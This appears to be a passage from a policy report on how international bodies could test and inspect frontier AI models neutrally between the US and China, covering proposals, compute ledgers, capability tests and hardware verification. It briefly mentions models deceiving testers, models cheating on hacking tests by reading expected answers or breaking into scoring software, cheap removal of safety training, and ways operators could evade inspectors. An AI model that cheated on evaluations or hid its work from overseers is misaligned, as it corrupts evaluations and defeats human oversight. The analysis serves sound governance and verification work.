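The most detailed plan is *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published in July 2026. It proposes an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that regulates Wall Street under government oversight. Companies would at first share frontier models voluntarily for testing, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States.

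The body would test for dangerous abilities, for example in cyberattacks and biology, and for signs that a model deceives its testers. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger became serious enough.

AI companies would probably provide most of the money. The board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives, and TechCentral reports that the independent experts would have a majority. The body's staff would work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories on tests related to national security. Hassabis did not say who would see the results.

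This design gives the testers some distance from the US government but ties them to the industry. Google would help pay for an organisation that tests both its own models and its competitors'. Foreign competitors could suspect the testers of favouring American companies, as Mexico's president did with the FAA. The body could also change its tests every quarter. This is sensible because models soon outgrow old tests, but it would give a Chinese developer that failed less reassurance than fixed rules could.

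Hassabis wants the tests to apply to frontier models from any country, but he doesn't explain how the body would get Chinese companies to submit theirs. Some of those companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, so anyone can run the models. The body could test such a model without China's permission, but it couldn't recall one that failed.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a related idea, an international forum, to government leaders at the G7 summit in June, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). He developed the idea in a newspaper article quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). The forum would set standards, analyse risks impartially and make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate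 and follow the rules". Government representatives and independent experts would take part. *Global rules for artificial intelligence* reports that Altman took international aviation standards and the IAEA as models.

Altman argued that no single country should dominate AI, but he wanted one country to lead his proposed forum. Access to American models would give other governments a good reason to join. It would also make the forum look less neutral, because the US government had just shown that it could withdraw that access without consulting anyone.

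Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a federal agency like the FAA, with legal power to block unsafe models. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), all three men wanted the United States, not rival national regimes, to set the terms for a body with international reach. Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called such efforts "a democratic vision for AI" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026). That may appeal to Canada or Japan, but it gives China reason to think the standards would concern its political system as well as its models.

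### Proposals for a wider membership

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The first signatories included 22 leaders from 20 countries, according to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (Office of the President of Finland, 2026). The signatories asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.

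The leaders also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when models cross certain capability thresholds. Anews reports that Støre compared it to the IAEA. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the signatories left the thresholds and testing rules for later negotiation. Leaving these open probably made it easier for leaders as different as those of Germany, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates to sign.

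Stubb would prefer an agency like the IAEA within the UN, but he wants to keep other options open so that nobody rejects the idea merely because the UN is involved, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. Støre hoped the G7 and the G20 would take up the idea because they are more focused.

On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, made a narrower proposal for an international body that would set containment standards for models capable of cyberattacks (Report, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026). Developers would at first keep such models disconnected from outside networks. The body would also keep a register of serious security incidents and eventually make it public. Governments could then check whether the body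 had recorded an American accident as fully as a Chinese one, although the register would depend on companies reporting their accidents.

China has founded its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, and eight more soon joined, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). The founders include Russia, Belarus, Brazil, Venezuela and ten African countries, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). WAICO is outside the UN system, but the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) says the purposes of the UN Charter will guide it. In August it was still settling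 its leadership and governance. Its announced aims are cooperation and global governance, which need not involve inspections.

The UN already has a scientific panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in their personal capacity and independently of governments and companies, according to IT-Online. The panel warned in its preliminary report that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, and in September it released a brief on the loss of human control. It assesses evidence for all governments but does not inspect them. Governments have less reason to attack a panel that never makes a finding against them, so even if they welcome its reports, they may not accept inspectors.

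| Proposal | Who would govern | Who would supply experts | Who would face inspection | Who would see results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | A board with independent experts | Its own staff, US agencies and laboratories, and outside auditors | Developers of frontier models released in the US | Undecided |
| Altman's forum | Governments and experts, led by the US | Independent specialists | Undecided | Undecided |
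| Institution in the Norwegian-Finnish call | UN members, if they agree to create it | Independent evaluators | Developers of frontier models | Governments would share incident reports |
| Body in the scientists' letter | Undecided | Undecided | Developers of models capable of cyberattacks | Eventually the public, for serious incidents |
| WAICO | Member states, with details unsettled | Undecided | Nobody so far | Undecided |
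| UN scientific panel | Its 40 members | Its 40 members | Nobody | All governments |

Except for the Hassabis plan, the sponsors have said little publicly about funding. Yet an AI body would need expensive computers and specialists, which would make it unusually dependent on its funders.

### How governments have responded

As long as testing is voluntary for American AI companies, China can fairly ask why a body led by the United States should compel Chinese companies to be tested. The US government has sent mixed signals about regulating AI. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior AI adviser until the end of June, said there would "not be an FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines. Axios reported in July that officials privately considered a completely hands-off approach untenable, since fears about cyberattacks had already forced them to improvise restrictions twice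 that summer. In September, six American companies signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures with no formal enforcement.

After Donald Trump visited Beijing in May, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, needed to work together, according to Zhu's *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (2026). But China also argues that safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers. China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026) includes a Chinese commentary that contrasts WAICO with an American approach based on export controls.

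The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, signed the Norwegian-Finnish call. Three weeks later the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with the risks from rogue AI. These positions are compatible, because the act governs Europe's own market while the call is about common international rules. But a government that considers its own law sufficient has less reason to accept an outside inspector.

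For countries without leading AI companies, access to the technology may matter as much as impartial testing. TechCentral objects that the Hassabis plan gives neither South Africa nor any other African state a say in which models reach its market. South Africa's president signed the Norwegian-Finnish call, in which the leaders also asked for wider access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. Kazakhstan's leader signed it too, and Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists the country among WAICO's founders, so its government evidently sees no need to choose between the call and WAICO.

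The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the call's original list. France then launched a separate declaration, the "Paris call for AI safety and security", on 9 November. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) lists the signatories as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway and ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also lists Japan.

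The signatories of the Paris call made non-binding commitments to common ways of assessing risk, early warnings of serious incidents and a public collection of non-sensitive results. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the American and Chinese governments did not sign, and neither did Google, although its AI chief had called for outside testing. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, joined the meeting and offered the AI Security Institute's expertise. He also plans to make AI a priority when Britain leads the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). China and the United States both belong to the G20, so either would find it harder to call an agreement made there the other's project.

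### What the two rivals have discussed directly

Shortly before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, two researchers from an unofficial US-China dialogue published proposals for military AI. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes them. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, argued that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wanted to ban AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons. He also proposed a hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments could not use the same phrase for different degrees of autonomy.

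Neither researcher proposed an inspection body, and neither government publicly endorsed the ideas. The ideas would still be useful to future inspectors, who could not apply a rule equally if the two countries understood it differently. The hotline may be less useful. Chinese officials did not answer American calls about a suspected spy balloon in 2023, and Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that they avoid speaking to Washington until their leaders have agreed on a response.

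Reuters reported that after the summit the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. The two governments had held a first round of talks in Geneva in May 2024, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, which warns that neither has the administrative machinery to develop and carry out agreements. China's foreign ministry handles AI through its arms control department, while in Washington several agencies share responsibility for it.

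Talks do not require either country to admit inspectors, so they show little about which inspectors each would trust. But Argentina and Brazil also began with political contacts.

### Starting with allies or with everyone

The best argument for starting with national or allied bodies is that they could test a dangerous model before its release. Suppose a company plans to release a model in six weeks, and its engineers suspect that it can break into hospital networks. Someone has to test it before then. British and American government institutes already test frontier models, and the US national laboratories have specialists in nuclear and biological weapons. Congress could also require American companies to hand over their models, which no UN body can do.

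Such a body could also punish a company that did not comply. Tom Wheeler, a Brookings fellow and former head of the US communications regulator, argues that comparable standards bodies, such as the Basel committee on banking, worked because non-compliance carried real penalties. Exclusion from the American market would be a severe penalty. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends that the G7 accept the companies' offer of common standards, involve governments and civil society in setting them, and make them enforceable. A universal treaty might take far longer to create such powers, if the test-ban treaty is any guide.

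Aviation offers some support for starting nationally, since the FAA's assessments came before ICAO's audits. But ICAO already had agreed standards, and both China and the United States were members. AI has no such organisation that could take over.

The case for including all states from the start is that rivals are more likely to accept rules they helped to write, and that the first arrangements tend to last. Accascina argues that governments will extend deals between companies and their home governments instead of replacing them. The IAEA's stalled enlargement of its Board supports his prediction. He also asks why only two countries should have the assurance of early testing when the same models will affect 191 others. He proposes a small UN evaluation unit that would use the UN's existing computing centre and invite the companies to extend their voluntary agreements to it.

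The unit would be cheap, and no government would need to ratify a treaty. However, it would depend on the kind of access that the United States stopped giving Britain. Accascina points out that inspection of the nuclear powers looked just as unlikely in 1953, four years before the IAEA was founded. But the IAEA's founders never made the United States or the Soviet Union open its weapons plants, whereas an AI body would have to examine the two leading powers' most valuable technology.

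Universal membership would not necessarily reassure the United States either. Most members would have no frontier companies and could vote for strict inspections they would never face. The United States already faced a hostile majority at the IAEA in 1982, in a dispute over Israel.

An allied body therefore seems the better choice for testing models in the next year or two, but a poor one for judging Chinese companies. Its founders could reduce this weakness by openly calling it an allied testing service and by stating in its first charter the terms on which China could join. If they gave themselves permanent seats and added China later, they would probably repeat the IAEA's long quarrel over its Board.

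### What China and the United States would each need

The most important change for China would be to separate the body's findings from American export controls. Even if the testers treated every company alike, the commerce secretary could block a model that had passed or spare an American one that had failed. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, called the June order "a standing policy tool" that Washington could use against any company it found inconvenient. The body's board has no power over the Commerce Department, so Congress would have to limit the department's discretion, or the American government would have to bind itself in an agreement with other states.

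China would also need to see how American models fared. American testers can download a Chinese model with published weights and examine it as often as they like, but Chinese testers cannot do the same with a closed American model. They would have to trust the body's claim that the American model faced the same test. The body could admit Chinese experts to tests of American models, or let a laboratory that both countries accept repeat the tests.

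Under the Hassabis plan, a Chinese developer of a closed model might have to expose its unreleased system to US national laboratories and federal agencies. After UNSCOM, China would expect American intelligence to try to exploit that access. To seem neutral to China, the body would need its own staff and computers, preferably in a third country, and a rule against passing on what it learned. Chinese companies would also have to help fund the body and hold some of its board seats, because otherwise their competitors would be paying for the examination.

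These changes might not be enough. Like Iran, China may care more about the consequences of passing a test than about who runs it. If passing led to easier access to the American market or to advanced chips, China would have a practical reason to tolerate a body it did not fully trust. Many in Washington would think this conceded too much for a safety test.

The United States would see a China-anchored body as neutral only if Chinese companies were the first to admit American testers to their unpublished models. WAICO is based in Shanghai, has Russia among its founders, and has no announced power to inspect Chinese developers. If its members chose a head and most of the staff from countries other than China, Washington would have less reason to expect Beijing to instruct them. Members could also require a large majority for any adverse finding, so that China's partners could not outvote the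 United States on their own.

Chinese officials would also have to answer inspectors faster. If they waited days for the leadership to agree on a reply, as Freeman describes, American officials would suspect that a company was using the time to hide something.

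## What neutral inspection of AI would require

AI inspectors would first need something to check. Nuclear inspectors can weigh plutonium, but a trained AI model is a very large file that its owner can copy and move. Most technical proposals therefore begin with the chips used to train models, which are easier to find because 100,000 of them fill large buildings and use about as much electricity as a small city.

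### A ledger for computing power

Developers train a model by running an enormous number of calculations, and more calculations usually produce a more capable model. EU law uses this number as a rough sign of risk. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) explains that Article 51 of the AI Act presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). The developer then has extra duties. But developers report the number themselves, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to check it.

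An inspection body could check the number with a ledger, much as nuclear inspectors compare a plant's records with its stock. One column shows how much work the chips could have done in a given period, and the other shows the work that the operator declared. If the columns nearly match, the operator had little capacity left for a secret project. The first column comes from a simple formula:

operations = chips × top speed × utilisation × time

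Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they average 40 per cent of that speed. In 90 days they would perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations, or 31 times the EU threshold.

If inspectors measure this total to within 3 per cent, they could be off by as much as 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is close to the threshold. The data centre performs that many operations in less than three days. As with plutonium, a small percentage error at a large facility can hide an amount that matters.

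Even 3 per cent is optimistic, because utilisation is hard to measure from outside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, puts utilisation anywhere from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. Inspectors can count chips and read electricity meters, but neither directly measures how fast the chips calculate. If the chips in the example really averaged 50 per cent utilisation, they performed another 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to train almost eight models at the threshold.

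Companies also get their own figures wrong. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, a 2026 paper, compares the utilisation reported by training software with measurements of the chips. For one job on 288 chips, the software reported 54 per cent and the measurement was 26 per cent, because the software used the wrong formula to count operations. For another type of model, the two figures came within 3 or 4 per cent of each other after engineers corrected a formula. An inspector who found the first discrepancy could easily have mistaken it for a false declaration, since an operator can exaggerate its declared work to hide another project.

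Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could assume the declared work ran about as efficiently as possible. An operator could not then hide a secret project by claiming its software was slow, but honest operators with less skilled engineers would have trouble accounting for all their chips. The oversight body could make the rule fairer by helping these operators improve their software, though rivals might object to the free technical assistance.

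### What the ledger misses

Better training methods gradually make any fixed threshold obsolete. If a model once took 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train and a new method halves that, the developer can train an equally capable model without crossing the EU's threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which advocates a worldwide means of pausing AI training, proposes lowering the threshold when a model reaches a given test score with less computing power than before. This makes technical sense but could look partisan. If a Chinese company found the new method and the body lowered the threshold a month later, China would suspect that the change targeted the company.

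The training ledger also omits much of what developers do afterwards. Ansari notes that they can transfer a large model's abilities to a smaller one, adjust an existing model or let a finished model calculate for longer before it answers. Some of these changes take very little computing power. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a commercial model's safety training with ten examples for less than 20 cents.

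Operators can also report their total computing accurately but misstate what it was used for. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer that claims to use 80 per cent of its chips to serve customers while the whole facility trains one model. The developer could also present one long training run as several unrelated ones. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a possible remedy. A processor beside each chip would attach a "receipt" to every result, recording the operations that produced it. Inspectors could add up the receipts from the start of training to the finished model, but existing chips do not produce them.

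Finally, inspectors need to know that the data centre exists. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites and other methods can still find most sites with about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, if nobody is trying to hide them. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

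An H100 is roughly as fast as the chips in the example. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 of them would reach the EU threshold in 29 days, and 1,000 would take a little under ten months. A violator willing to wait could therefore cross the threshold at a site that satellites would probably miss. Koopmanschap and Barten also estimate that on the order of a million AI chips worldwide have no known owner. As in Iraq before 1991, perfect accounts at declared sites would not rule out secret sites.

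### Tests of what a model can do

Inspectors could instead test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a power company's network. This is closer to what governments worry about, but it gives inspectors more discretion because they choose the tasks, the tools the model may use and how many times it may try.

They also have to decide how to score a model that cheats, for example by finding the expected answers in the testing software. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of the tasks it completes in half of its attempts, based on how long they take a skilled person. A hypothetical model might score 10 hours if the testers count cheating as failure and 70 hours if they count it as success. If a treaty required extra safeguards above 40 hours, the developer would have to provide them only if the testers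 counted cheating as success.

As a simpler example, suppose the limit is solving half of 100 hacking tasks, and a model solves 45 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 35. Its score is 45 per cent if the testers count cheating as failure, 56 per cent if they leave those tasks out, and 65 per cent if they count cheating as success. Each rule can be defended. A model that copied an answer has not shown that it can do the task, but one that broke into the scoring program to get it may have shown a more worrying skill.

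States therefore need to agree on the rule on cheating before the test, while none of them knows whose model it will help. Once the results are in, an American official and a Chinese official can each find a respectable reason to prefer the rule that favours their own country's company. If a model cheats in a way nobody foresaw, a panel could judge the case from records that don't identify the developer, much as laboratories that test for chemical weapons analyse unlabelled samples.

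The body could publish its scoring rules but would have to keep many of the tasks secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass. A state whose company failed could not then examine those tasks. Releasing them after each round would help, but the body would have to write new ones.

Inspectors also have to confirm that the model they tested is the one the company uses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) treats the authenticity of tests as a separate problem from monitoring chips. One method is to compute a "hash" of the tested model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file but does not reveal its contents. Inspectors could later compare this code with the hash of the model in use.

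Al Ramiah and colleagues argue against using capability tests as the main trigger for restrictions, because tests can miss dangers nobody thought to look for. They prefer a count of operations, which leaves less room for argument. An oversight body could use the count to decide which models to test. Developers would then know in advance when to expect inspectors, although the test results would still depend on the inspectors' judgement.

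### Too few independent inspectors

Large AI systems are concentrated in two countries. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in AI clusters and China about 15 per cent. Engineers who have trained the largest models mostly work for a few companies in these two countries, so an inspector who understands a Chinese system may have worked, or may later work, for an American competitor.

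Specialists in hardware security are also scarce. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States had perhaps 100 to 200, including graduate students, and only a handful of groups that were very good at attacking hardware. Another estimated that Europe had at least 200. Europe could therefore supply some staff, though China may not consider a Dutch or British engineer neutral.

The body could train its own inspectors and give them long contracts, with a waiting period before they join a company it inspects. UNMOVIC trained staff from dozens of countries, so this needs no new technology. The main objection is that AI methods change quickly, so an inspector who has spent six years away from a leading company may be independent but out of date. Returning to industry every two years may keep an inspector's knowledge current but make them less independent.

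### Testing a model without taking it away

A company that has spent billions of dollars on a model will not want to give inspectors its weights, because anyone who copied them would have the model. Governments have sided with companies on such matters before. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that the United States rejected a proposed method of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention partly to protect proprietary information.

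Baker and colleagues propose a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that both sides guard. The company would load its model, the inspectors would load their test, and the cluster would release only a yes or no on whether the model complied. Neither side would see the other's files. This resembles managed access at a chemical plant, where an instrument reports only banned substances.

Nobody has shown that such a cluster could withstand a determined government. Even if the cluster worked, the accused state would find a bare "no" hard to accept, because it couldn't see which task the model failed or whether the test was faulty. Longer results would explain more but could leak the company's methods. A reasonable compromise would be to let the accused state request more detail about its own model, since it has the most to gain from an explanation and the secrets belong to its company.

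### Equipment that one side designed

A trusted cluster, like most other methods of checking, also needs chips. The American company Nvidia designs many of the leading AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced ones. China could suspect that a chip that reports its own activity also reports to Washington. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) confirms that technical design cannot rule this out. A manufacturer and a spy agency could together produce a false certificate that looked valid.

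Ansari rated 20 ways of using hardware to monitor or enforce rules on AI. A selection shows that the more ambitious ones are also the least ready:

| Method | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to data centres | Inspectors examine the chips and equipment | Usable now |
| Location checks | Distant servers time a chip's reply, which cannot travel faster than light | Near-term, using software |
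| Counters on chips | Each chip records the operations it performs | Needs research and development |
| Proof of training | The developer saves snapshots so that inspectors can repeat parts of the training | Needs research and development |
| Joint approval | Several governments must sign before a large training run can start | Speculative |

Ansari cites an estimate that counters on chips could take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. If the work began at the end of 2026, they would come into general use between 2032 and 2034.

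Another approach is to monitor from outside the chips, with equipment that both sides can watch. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. It computes hashes of the data passing through and sends only these to the inspectors, while the operator keeps the data. Inspectors can later pick hashes at random and demand the data behind them, which a secure facility checks against the operator's declarations. If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one.

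Glass splitters divide the light in the cables so that each side can check the other's equipment. Both sides contribute to any random numbers the device needs. Neither side therefore has to trust a processor the other supplied. If this design works, it would be a better basis for neutrality than asking China to trust an American chip.

The device is so far only a design, although Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration within months. It depends on guards to ensure that no other connection leaves the building, and even then an operator could hide some information in a model's ordinary answers. The device is meant to stop a company from getting the results of secret work out of the data centre, but it does not directly prevent the work.

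### Inspection as a cover for spying

The hidden antennas in Iraq give governments good reason to ask what else an inspector's meter records. Baker and colleagues suggest two practices that the IAEA already uses. Inspectors would read the meters on site, under the owner's supervision, instead of having them transmit data, and the owner could take apart a random sample of the devices. Both practices are simple and ready to use, but random sampling is unlikely to catch a single bug. If one of 1,000 meters contains a microphone and the owner opens 50, the chance of finding it is 5 per cent.

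The purpose of the data matters as much as the equipment. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines ways to check where exported chips are, who uses them and for what, all of which could be in place within about a year. The US export-control agency, exporters or accredited auditors would do the checking. Avellar and Grunewald think the same methods could help monitor international agreements. China would probably see export enforcement and treaty monitoring differently, since the United States could use the results of export checks to cut off China's chip supply. Independent auditors could reduce this problem if they reported only to the international body, but Washington would then have less reason to pay for them.

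Staff interviews are also ready to use, but they are even more sensitive. Baker and colleagues suggest that a company regularly send employees to a building controlled by the inspectors, where they could report violations in private. Every visit would last the same time, so that its length couldn't identify an informant. Rewards or asylum might encourage people to speak. These precautions protect employees, but a host government would struggle to tell such a building from a foreign intelligence station.

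*The Closing Window* (2026) describes a cruder option for states that trust none of these methods. They could disconnect their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm that the power is off. Anyone can understand this check, and chips that are off aren't running anything secret. But they also earn nothing, so few governments would accept this except in an emergency.

### Companies between states and inspectors

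A treaty binds governments, but private companies own most of the leading models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that national regulators inspect the companies and an international agency monitor the regulators. Countries without a certified regulator would not be able to import the most advanced chips. Chennery and colleagues also recommend starting with governments' oversight of their own laboratories while preparing an international inspectorate.

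ICAO already works in much this way, since its auditors examine aviation authorities and leave those authorities to inspect the airlines in most cases. This would keep foreign inspectors out of most company buildings. It is less reassuring where a government wants its companies to win, because the regulator may overlook what a rival's inspector would report. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how China and the United States would verify each other's domestic enforcement. The international body would probably need to join some randomly chosen inspections and publish how many it joined in each country. Belfield's incentive has a separate drawback, because the United States and its allies control much of the chip supply and could punish a country whether or not the agency had certified it.

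### An inspection in Veland

Suppose a treaty requires companies to declare every model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and submit it for testing. A company in Veland runs the data centre from the earlier example. It declares that it used 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations in the past 90 days, all on three models that it has submitted. Veland's regulator passes the declaration to the international secretariat, which tells the governing body only that the declaration has arrived. If the secretariat circulated the details, Veland's rival would learn how Veland's leading company divides its computing power.

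The secretariat chooses which data centre to inspect by lot. Veland can watch the draw, so it has little reason to suspect that a rival's intelligence service chose the site. Acting on a tip might have been more likely to catch cheating, but Veland would have wanted to know where the tip came from.

No one on the team comes from Veland or its main rival. The company covers its cooling system, a trade secret, and shows the inspectors the rest. The 100,000 chips sit in 12,500 servers, and the inspectors open 300 of these servers at random. If someone has tampered with 1 per cent of the servers, the inspectors have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. They find no tampering, and the electricity meters show that the chips ran throughout the 90 days.

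At the treaty's standard utilisation of 40 per cent, the chips could have performed 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations. The declaration covers 87.5 per cent of that. The remaining 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations would be enough to train almost four secret models at the threshold. The company replies that its software is inefficient and that utilisation averaged 35 per cent, which would explain the entire gap.

The inspectors repeat part of the training in a trusted cluster, using the company's software, and measure 35 per cent. This supports the company but does not clear it, because the company could have used faster software during the 90 days, given the inspectors a slower version and spent the time it saved on a secret model. Records of the chips' power use might settle the question, since different software usually leaves a different pattern. Two of the body's experts think the pattern matches and one does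 not. If the dissenter once worked for a competitor, Veland will say so, and if the secretariat leaves the dissent out of its report, the rival will accuse it of a cover-up.

Baker and colleagues list possible responses to an ambiguous result, starting with a request for clarification and a closer investigation. In an extreme case, the body could demand that the company switch off its chips while inspectors investigate. At 2 dollars per chip per hour, the shutdown would cost 4.8 million dollars a day. If a foreign competitor released a new model during that time, Veland would suspect that the shutdown was meant to help that competitor. The treaty could reduce this suspicion by stating in advance what evidence justifies a shutdown and by compensating the company if inspectors find nothing.

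In its finding, the secretariat can report that it could not account for 12.5 per cent of the data centre's capacity, which is a measurement, or that Veland probably trained an undeclared model, which is an accusation. Veland would dispute even the measurement, because it depends on the assumed 40 per cent. Its complaint would be fair if the secretariat took that figure from the best American companies after seeing Veland's declaration. The complaint would be much weaker if the members had set the figure for this type of chip before any inspections, and if Veland could see that the same calculation had left 9 per cent unexplained at an American data centre and 11 per cent at a Chinese one.

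The rival could still insist that a secret model exists. Inspectors could recount the chips, but by then the model might be on a drive in another building.
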